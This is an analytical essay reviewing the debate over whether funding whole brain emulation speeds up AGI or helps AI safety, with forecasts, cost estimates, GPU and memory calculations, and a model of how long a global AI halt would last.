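Copying a brain without understanding it might avoid speeding up dangerous AI. Someone with a machine that recorded the position of every atom in a brain could simulate the atoms without learning how the brain works. The author accepts this argument but notes that nobody has such a machine. Real projects save effort by modelling neurons and testing small circuits, which produces the knowledge they were trying to avoid. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy just a piece of cortex.

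A secret project would have to employ a lot of people for many years, and some would leave and take what they knew with them. Even if they said nothing about methods, rivals could learn a lot just from hearing that something was possible.

Engineers could also leave out the slow changes inside neurons, on the theory that these contain the dangerous learning algorithms. The author thinks the resulting frozen emulation would be about as useful as a language model. Filling the gaps with machine learning, as lo-fi methods do, would show AI developers how to do the same.

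One commenter proposed working up from fruit flies through mice to small primates, and said that an emulated mouse would not turn into a superintelligence however long it ran. The author worries that other people could multiply the size of the mouse cortex and train it as part of an AI system. Nobody knows whether an enormous mouse cortex would be better than the networks that companies already have. A commenter who was sceptical of the whole argument doubted that anything learned from scans would be better than those networks. The commenter said that people can already read every activation in an artificial network, and that this has not given them a theory of intelligence.

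The same commenter thought leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brain research. The author replied that uploads are supposed to rescue humanity by doing something the companies' AI can't, such as quickly making themselves more intelligent. In that case, a project that gets close to an upload has given a computer an ability that the companies' AI lacks. If uploads have no such ability, it is unclear why they would be decisive.

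This is a good answer to anyone who expects uploads to outthink every AI, but a weaker one to people who want uploads because they might be trustworthy. An upload no more capable than existing AI could still be useful for checking an AI's work if others had good reason to trust its motives.

### When the author would accept the research

The essay lists several conditions under which its conclusion would be wrong. Partial emulations might be harder to exploit than the author thinks. An emulation of only the brain's electrical activity, without learning, might be both easy and useful. If full emulation were fairly easy, researchers might reach it before anyone could exploit the intermediate steps. Some beliefs about the wider strategic situation would also justify a crash programme.

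Another exception would arise if a company had already discovered the brain's most important algorithms but had not finished turning them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, so it might make sense to gather the remaining data and race to build an upload. The author still expects the remaining data to be dangerous, since they would be the last thing needed to build something very powerful.

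The author is also less worried about connectomics than about other emulation research, and believes "a little bit" that connectomics could help on balance. Steven Byrnes believes this much more strongly.

### Why Byrnes would map the hypothalamus first

In the comments, Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay about projects that aim at full human uploads. He thinks connectomics should be judged separately, and has argued since 2023 that it would probably make the arrival of AGI safer.

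He argues that researchers should work out what he calls the steering subsystem, which supplies drives, well before they work out how the learning subsystem learns. Otherwise, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to give them anything like compassion. He thinks neuroscience is currently going in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and they look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these feed signals into the learning system. The cortex is probably also easier to work out, because it seems to use much the same learning algorithm throughout.

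He then considers whether it would be better for someone to work out the cortex's algorithm sooner or later:

- A later date leaves more time for alignment research, which he considers very important.
- A later date also makes it more likely that AGI will come from some other kind of AI research first. He doesn't think this favours either side much.
- Politics, computer security, chip supply and the risk of engineered pandemics will all change in the meantime. He sees no clear overall direction in these changes.

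The extra time for alignment research decides it, so he hopes the cortex will keep its secret for as long as possible.

Despite this view, he wants better brain maps, because he thinks a map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned. It is like having the weights of a trained network, which give only indirect evidence of how the training worked. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and he doubts that a complete map would add much to them.

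Byrnes describes the innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand specialised groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten more groups each year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Researchers know a lot about the circuits for hunger because they matter for obesity, but few have had a reason to study most of the others. A connectome could show which groups are worth the slow laboratory work. Byrnes would most like human data, because human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He would also like the map to include neuropeptide receptors.

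A whole-brain map would include the cortex too, and according to the essay, publishing one would make partial emulations easier to build. The human cortex might also differ enough from the mouse's to give AI developers new ideas. Byrnes answers that a small laboratory can measure anything about a patch of cortex that a large mapping project would, so most of this information is already available.

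A more cautious project could map only the steering subsystem, which Byrnes estimates is about 4% of the brain. But this map would cut off the long connections from the cortex and amygdala, and his theory relies on those connections to explain how a thought triggers a feeling. Researchers would have to decide how many of the connections to follow.

Byrnes also considers it impractical to run a brain without understanding it. He says that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it had to simulate every transistor. This helps his case for connectomics, because it suggests that nobody could load a brain map into a computer and get a working mind. But it counts against uploading, because if researchers have to understand the brain's algorithms before they can run a brain, they will acquire the most dangerous knowledge before they have an upload. Byrnes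 drew much the same conclusion in 2023. In the best outcome he could see, researchers would already have complete human connectomes in storage when someone worked out the algorithms. Uploads might then arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AGI, and with very good secrecy and some luck, they might arrive a few years before it.

### How much risk is worth taking

Byrnes also disagrees with the essay about how much acceleration to accept in return for progress on alignment. He thinks some is acceptable, but only for a lot of progress. His test is whether people would have to make a discovery anyway to build AGI. If they would, publishing it early only brings AGI closer. Research on reward functions passes the test, because developers can build an AGI without knowing which rewards would make it safe, so no one will find that out unless they look for it.

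The author agrees that work on reward functions is probably safe but expects it to fail for the same reason: nobody can understand what a very intelligent mind will end up valuing without understanding how its intelligence works, and gaining that understanding is the dangerous part. The author also distrusts anyone's ability to pick out the good projects, because many people have claimed to be accepting a little acceleration for a lot of safety, and funders believed them, with bad results. The author compares this to a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, but where the buyer can't tell which car it is and should shop elsewhere.

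Their forecasts also differ. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and believes that treaties and professional stigma could delay it substantially. As a rough illustration, the author would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade. Byrnes thinks there is a somewhat less than 50% chance that AGI is more than 20 years away, and that a long pause is very unlikely. But he imagines a bare-bones human connectome in 2040 at the earliest, followed by years of interpretation, so his plan also needs AGI to arrive fairly slowly. They agreed to end the discussion there.

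### Flourish and Astera

Investment in Flourish, a New York company, is a partial test of whether AI developers want this kind of knowledge. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which cites a report in *Wired*. About a fifth came from Bezos, and the other investors included Alphabet's investment arm GV. The founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier played a key role in developing Internet Explorer.

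Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than language models. It plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to study cortical columns, small structures that many researchers believe are important for processing information. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. This is almost exactly the research that Byrnes hopes will go slowly. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it hopes to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is working on a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training.

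Flourish had no product, benchmark results or released model at the time of the investment, according to i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* (2026). The investment shows that people will pay a lot to try to turn brain data into AI. This supports the claim that developers would try to use whatever emulation researchers made available, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. If Flourish fails even with its own microscopes and hundreds of millions of dollars, that will be fairly good evidence that partial knowledge of the cortex is hard to exploit. If it succeeds, critics of emulation research will have an example of such knowledge being used to build AI, which they currently lack.

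Astera, where Byrnes works, is making a similar bet. Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, funded with more than $600 million over ten years. Two months later, its co-founder committed more than $1 billion over the coming decade to brain-inspired AGI that is meant to be "safe, efficient and aligned" (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Astera calls the search for alternative architectures a strategic imperative because it considers current models far less efficient than brains (*Neuro-AI* page).

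Researchers' stated concern for safety offers little reassurance. Byrnes warns that researchers looking for something more powerful than language models often describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust. He thinks most of them are sincere, and that their sincerity makes them better at convincing colleagues and regulators.

### The estimate of about a day

All this leaves open how much sooner AGI would arrive. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring it forward by roughly a day. The calculation is in an appendix that Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote, but it is simple enough to check:

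days gained = 365 × f × ($100 million ÷ S)

Here f is the share of AI progress that comes from relevant neuroscience, and S is the world's annual spending on that neuroscience. The number of years until AGI cancels out because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes $100 million a smaller part of the total spending.

djbinder puts S at $1–2 billion, leaving out clinical research, so that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. The central value of f is 3%. The result is 365 × 0.03 × 0.07, or about 0.8 days. When both inputs vary, the range is 0.2 to 4 days.

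The 3% comes from two rough comparisons. djbinder sorted the major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. By a generous count, neuroscience deserves 20% of the credit over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Even the standard examples are doubtful. Richard Sutton developed his learning algorithm nearly a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors in a matching way, so the discovery confirmed the idea but did not inspire it. Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, also says the two fields have diverged.

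The other comparison is of spending. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and $2–4 billion on neuroscience that bears on computation, about 2% as much. If neuroscience contributed far more than that, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. The argument is weak because companies often neglect research that may take decades to pay off, as djbinder partly concedes. The appendix uses $2–4 billion here but $1–2 billion for S, and using the larger figure in both places would cut the estimate to less than half a day.

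The result rises in proportion to f. If $100 million stays at 7% of annual spending, the numbers are:

| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Days gained |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 7.7 |
| 100% | 26 |

Even if all AI progress came from neuroscience, spending $100 million on brain research would bring AGI forward by less than a month, which is a strong reason not to worry much about grants of ordinary size. But a serious attempt at an upload would cost far more. At the 2024 Berkeley workshop's figure of $2–4 billion, the same formula gives 15 to 31 days if 3% of AI progress comes from neuroscience, and 51 to 102 days if 10% does.

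The formula also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. Critics of emulation deny this, because emulation researchers are deliberately trying to get the brain's abilities into a computer. These critics also worry more about a single breakthrough than about steady contributions. djbinder accounts for a breakthrough by supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight that brings AGI forward by five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%, which djbinder calls generous.

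On those assumptions, a $100 million project has about a 1 in 700 chance of producing the breakthrough. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. For the central estimate to be right, the chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,400. Nobody has evidence to distinguish between these probabilities, so the one-day figure is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem.

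The harm would also be concentrated in certain situations, which an average hides. If developers reach AGI with something like current methods in the next few years, brain research will hardly affect the date. It could matter much more if those methods stall, or if governments agree to stop large training runs. Those are also the futures in which uploads have the best chance of arriving first. The essay's author is particularly worried about a pause, because it would still allow emulation research as a way to look for new algorithms, which need little computing power and are hard to police.

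## Whether emulation could arrive in time and at a usable cost

Emulation can only help with AI safety if it arrives before AGI, or if people hold AI back long enough for emulation to catch up. Current forecasts put a human emulation at least two decades away. An AGI could probably finish developing one in about a year, but the first emulations would still cost far more to run than human researchers cost to employ.

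### When people expect a human emulation

| Forecaster | Date | Cost | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McIntyre, 2023 | By 2028 | Under $100 million for the scan | AI learns to work out a brain's function from its structure |
| David Dalrymple, 2023 | Before 2040 | About $120 billion for microscopes | Unlimited funding, and a way to label many proteins at once |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Researchers first emulate a fish or fly, then a mouse |

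McIntyre gave the five-year estimate at the Oxford workshop. According to the Foresight Institute, McIntyre argued that transformers, the networks behind large language models, could learn the structure of the brain much as they learned language. In McIntyre's plan, a team would practise on simpler animals and then scan every synapse within a year. McIntyre hoped that transformers able to take in unlimited past activity would capture plasticity. The five years end in May 2028, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

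Dalrymple planned around AGI arriving in ten years. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, he calculated that imaging a human brain in that time would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. The total, $120 billion, is over a thousand times McIntyre's figure for the scan. Using X-rays from synchrotrons, a type of particle accelerator, might cost $3 billion and require 300 beamlines for ten years. But X-rays can distinguish very few proteins, so this would work only if a synapse's size and shape reveal its chemistry.

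Logan Collins, who is developing the X-ray method, had estimated that one beamline could image a human brain in about a year. Dalrymple estimated 3,000 beamline-years. He attributed part of the difference to the finer resolution he wanted, and guessed that Collins was too optimistic about how many improvements could be combined. Collins replied that newer calculations allowed for finer resolution. Scanning is probably the best understood step in emulation, so such a large disagreement about it is a good reason to distrust any precise date for the whole project.

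In the most careful forecast, Schons estimates that a convincing emulation of a fly or young fish could arrive within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, a first mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human in the late 2040s. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation as late as the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports an older forecast by Anders Sandberg with a median of 2064, which is within that range. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is similarly hopeful about emulating small animals in the next several years, but suggests only that human emulation might happen "in our lifetime".

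The budget also depends on falling prices. Schons estimates that a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, more than the forecast for the entire emulation.

These dates are for a generic human brain. In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder adds that the forecasts generally seem to mean a frozen emulation that behaves plausibly for a few seconds. An upload that could do months of research as a particular person would come later.

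Less ambitious projects are slow too. Stanford's digital brain project will spend five years collecting data, finishing around 2031. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project's usefulness and feasibility are still in question.

### How this compares with AGI forecasts

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's target rather than a neutral forecast, and an automated researcher would not necessarily be an AGI. But if OpenAI gets close to that date, a human emulation would arrive about twenty years too late even on the optimistic forecast.

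Other forecasts leave emulation more time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. If those dates are right, emulation and AI this capable would arrive close together. However, outperforming these professionals is a harder milestone than most definitions of AGI. Benjamin Todd also found, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), that both groups had recently underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which leaves almost no overlap with the forecasts for emulation.

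AI will also speed up emulation research. Schons expects it to help enormously with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply, because the work has dozens of interdependent stages, many of which involve handling tissue. If a project needed 14 years of analysis and design and six years of laboratory work, it would still take six years even if AI made the analysis and design instantaneous. Dalrymple expected AI to help first with computer vision, then with modelling neurons, and last with manufacturing and repairing huge numbers of microscopes. An AI that could manage the whole process would already be close to AGI, so it would come too late for emulation to arrive before AGI.

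Another reason to continue emulation research is that AI progress might stall. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene 2024) starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that it is "this decade or bust" for AGI, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on computing so quickly. If the decade ends without AGI, the wait could be long, and emulation might catch up. This is a sensible argument for maintaining a small field, but it is weaker than it was in 2024 because AI has advanced so quickly since then.

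### Why an AGI would still need about a year

If emulation comes after AGI, the length of the delay becomes important. djbinder assumes that AGI quickly leads to superintelligent AI, which makes tracing neurons and designing experiments almost free, and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. Three slow steps remain:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
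| Test the whole method on mice | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These times add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder thinks about six months is possible if everything works the first time, but that more than a year is more realistic. The memo's summary, however, suggests several years.

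The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A test on mice is of little use without roughly correct rules for how their neurons behave, and nobody should destroy a volunteer's brain before the method has worked on a mouse. A cautious team might also want to test it on monkeys first.

For the first step, researchers would grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it and measure its molecules. The process kills the neuron, so each experiment can measure it at only one moment. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, because nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

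Computer simulations of the molecules could replace many of the experiments. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an experimental one. A very capable AI could make the simulations cheaper, but it could not make real neurons mature much faster. Researchers would probably still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

More money would shorten the scan. Imaging a brain in a year would take about 16,000 of the faster microscopes that developers hope to build, so doing it in three months would take 64,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. djbinder thinks the faster microscopes are simple enough to mass-produce while the neuron experiments are running. A superintelligent AI with plenty of factories could plausibly make them that quickly, but this is one of the jobs Dalrymple expected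 AI to take over last.

A year may also be too short to show that an upload is trustworthy. Researchers can run an emulated mouse at five times normal speed, but they can't speed up the living mouse they compare it with. To check whether an emulation changes over six months as a real animal does, someone must have observed a real animal for six months. Researchers could prepare cheaply by recording these observations before AGI arrives.

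AI would keep improving throughout that year. One commenter on the uploading dialogue expected that by the time uploads were running, something else would have used the same computing power and knowledge to overtake them.

### Why memory sets the number of chips

Emulating a human brain in real time would take an enormous computer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of a report, estimates that it needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1–3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It identifies memory and the connections between chips as the main bottlenecks.

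djbinder explains why arithmetic is the smaller problem. The most straightforward program updates each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of these updates do nothing useful. A better program leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives and then calculates how it has changed in the meantime. With this method and less precise arithmetic, djbinder estimates that the calculations would need the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, a widely used graphics processor (GPU) for AI, instead of about 450,000.

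The computer still has to remember the state of every synapse, even if the synapse is inactive. With plasticity included, this takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number required is:

3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 GPUs

djbinder's central estimate is lower because it assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses. This would reduce the memory to about 2 petabytes and the number of GPUs to about 25,000, which djbinder rounds down to 20,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after losing so many synapses, and without that saving the cost is about $80,000 an hour. On the other hand, chips with twice as much memory would halve the number needed.

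A commenter on the uploading dialogue reached a much higher figure by scaling up from GPT-4. After allowing for the brain's extra synapses, continuous learning and a simulated body, the commenter estimated that one upload would need 1.2 million older GPUs, costing about $30 billion and using 300 megawatts. This is roughly in line with djbinder's estimate of 400,000 to 1 million H100s for the straightforward program, so most of the disagreement is about whether the software savings will work at this scale.

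### Why early emulations would not be much faster than people

Sceptics and supporters also disagree about speed. djbinder's simulated neurons need updating every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the GPUs have to finish one step before any can begin the next. To run at N times human speed, they have to finish each step in

100 ÷ N microseconds

With 20,000 GPUs, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves nine for sending signals between chips. Ten times human speed allows only 10 microseconds, less than the update alone takes. More GPUs would shorten the update but raise the cost. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in 1 microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back, so extra GPUs would not help.

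Even five times human speed is optimistic compared with existing simulations. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, even with simpler neurons and far fewer synapses than a real brain. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the GPUs. Running a more realistic brain at five times human speed would require a 600-fold speedup on a machine of broadly similar size. Newer chips and better software should help a great deal. At the Fudan speed, however, an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour to run would take 120 hours to do one hour of thinking, at a cost of $4.8 million.

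### Cannell's cost test

At one to five times human speed, $40,000 buys one to five hours of thought, so each hour costs $8,000 to $40,000. djbinder compares this with a senior professional at $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation might take several hours and cost roughly a million times as much. The same 20,000 GPUs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model at once. Future models may need more GPUs per copy, but emulations would still be at a great disadvantage.

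Cannell (2023) argues in *The Economic Parity Challenge* that emulations can pay for themselves only if they cost no more than AGI. Cannell focuses on the cost of imaging a brain and compares it with the cost of training an AGI. The two are alike in that developers pay once and can then make as many copies as they like. djbinder puts the cost of an efficient human scan at about $4 billion. If 100 copies then ran for a year, the scan would add about $4,600 per hour to the cost of each copy, compared with $40,000 per hour for computing. Running costs would therefore rule out parity for early emulations even if the scan were free.

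If computing prices halved every two years, the price of running an emulation at five times human speed would fall from $40,000 to $1,000 an hour in about 11 years. The emulation would then cost as much per hour of work as the senior professional. Cheaper computing would also make AI cheaper, so emulations might become competitive with people but never with AI. Distilling an emulation into a smaller network could cut the cost further, but as with any lo-fi copy, nobody knows how much of the person the smaller network would preserve.

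Cannell makes an exception for a few uploads, which might be worth paying more for if they could make sure that AGI behaved as people wanted, because AGI would then take over most of the work. This case is much closer to the safety proposal, which needs a small number of trusted researchers rather than a profitable workforce.

Twenty uploads working for two years at five times human speed would use about $14 billion of computing, or $18 billion including one brain scan. They would need 400,000 GPUs, which is 1% of the 40 million H100-equivalents that djbinder expects the world to have at the end of 2026. The $18 billion would buy 200 years of experience, including any sleep, at $90 million a year. That is far too expensive for ordinary research, but a government or large AI company could afford it if those years were likely to prevent a catastrophe. The cost is therefore a stronger argument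 against an economy of uploads than against a small safety team, for which timing is a bigger problem than money.

### Whether a halt would buy enough time

If companies keep improving AI after AGI, djbinder sees no way for uploads to matter, because AI would be far ahead by the time the first upload was running. The best hope for uploads is therefore a worldwide halt to AI development, during which researchers use existing AI to finish an upload.

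A halt might need to last about a year if it begins once AI can do most of the research, but 20 years or more if it begins while humans still have to do the difficult parts. Suppose a halt has the same chance of collapsing every month. To have a 50% chance of lasting 12 months, it would need an average life of about 17 months, and to have the same chance of lasting 20 years, it would need an average life of about 29 years.

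A later halt needs less time, but people would have to consider the AI safe enough to run a huge neuroscience programme and yet too dangerous to improve. If they trusted it that far, they could also ask it to work on alignment directly, and they might get a useful answer before the upload was ready. Supporters could reply that an AI's work on mice is easier to check than its work on aligning a superintelligence.

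Some supporters also hope that uploads would make a halt easier to maintain, because they could produce new science without superintelligence and might earn enough to buy a large share of the world's GPUs. But early uploads would cost $8,000 or more per hour of thought, which is too expensive for them to do either on a useful scale.

### What a faster start would gain

djbinder uses a simple model to ask how much it would help to fund emulation now. Let h be the chance per month that the halt collapses. The chance that it lasts t months is then e^(−ht). Suppose the first upload would be ready at month T, and funding brings it forward by Δ months. The funding makes a difference only if the halt collapses after the new date but before the old one. The chance of that is

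e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

where the approximation works when Δ is small. A very stable halt would have lasted until the upload was ready anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse too soon even with the funding. The gain is largest in between, at h = 1/T, when the average halt lasts exactly as long as the upload takes. Substituting this value gives a maximum gain of

Δ ÷ (eT)

djbinder takes T as 12 months and Δ as 0.3 months, about nine days. The maximum is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. Since the halt is unlikely to have exactly the best collapse rate, djbinder uses 0.3% in later calculations.

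The nine days come from estimates of how much a $100 million investment before AGI would shorten the work after it:

| AGI arrives in | Total emulation spending before AGI | Time this saves after AGI | Share from the $100 million | Time the $100 million saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
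| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The third column matters most, and it is guesswork. djbinder expects an AGI to redo most of the earlier work better and faster, and thinks that working out how neurons change will require something close to AGI. A field with fewer than 500 people also can't absorb a lot of money quickly, because new staff need years of training. These are good reasons to expect a small saving. But in the same memo, djbinder allows 3 to 12 months after AGI for the neuron experiments, so if researchers finished them beforehand, the saving would be at least ten times what djbinder assumes.

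With T still at 12 months, the exact formula gives these maximum gains:

| Time saved (Δ) | Largest gain in the chance of finishing before the halt collapses |
|---|---|
| 0.3 months | 0.9% |
| 1 month | 3% |
| 3 months | 11% |
| 6 months | 25% |

A saving of several months would be worthwhile if a halt was likely. It is also a reason to fund plasticity research before buying thousands of microscopes, since an AI-assisted industry could build microscopes later but could not make neurons mature much faster. djbinder agrees that plasticity research would be the most valuable preparation, but considers it the least likely to succeed.

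### The six-week delay of November 2026

The one recent delay by a leading company was much shorter than a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and other companies were free to carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

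Emulation needs a halt that binds every company able to build more powerful AI, and current practice is far from that. If halts lasted six weeks on average, as Anthropic's delay did, and collapsed at random, only about 1 in 6,000 would last a year. This is not a fair way to predict how long a treaty would last, because Anthropic chose a short delay for its own purposes and nothing had collapsed.

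### Whether the research is worth funding

To estimate the value of the $100 million, djbinder multiplies the 0.3% by two more guesses. The first is a 1% chance that the world halts AI development and that uploads turn out to be useful, made up of a 10% chance for each. The second is that, in such a world, finishing an upload before the halt collapses would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

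0.3% × 1% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

The investment would therefore have about a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, or 0.003 percentage points per $1 billion. djbinder expects the first few million dollars to do the most good, so a $10 million investment would reduce the risk by 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion and might be worthwhile. A $1 billion investment would reduce it by only 0.0005 percentage points, because djbinder assumes that it would save just half a month.

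Different guesses can lead to a different conclusion. If $1 billion saved six months and everything else stayed the same, it would score about 0.006, still below the score for the $10 million investment. If the chance of a halt in which uploads were useful also rose from 1% to 10%, the score would be 0.06, above the 0.015 that djbinder thinks might be worthwhile. The $10 million investment would still be better value, because the higher chance would raise its score to 0.15. Both changes are large and hard to justify on present evidence. Spending a few million dollars a year on plasticity experiments and long-term animal records is much easier to defend than a crash programme, at least until governments show they can maintain a halt.
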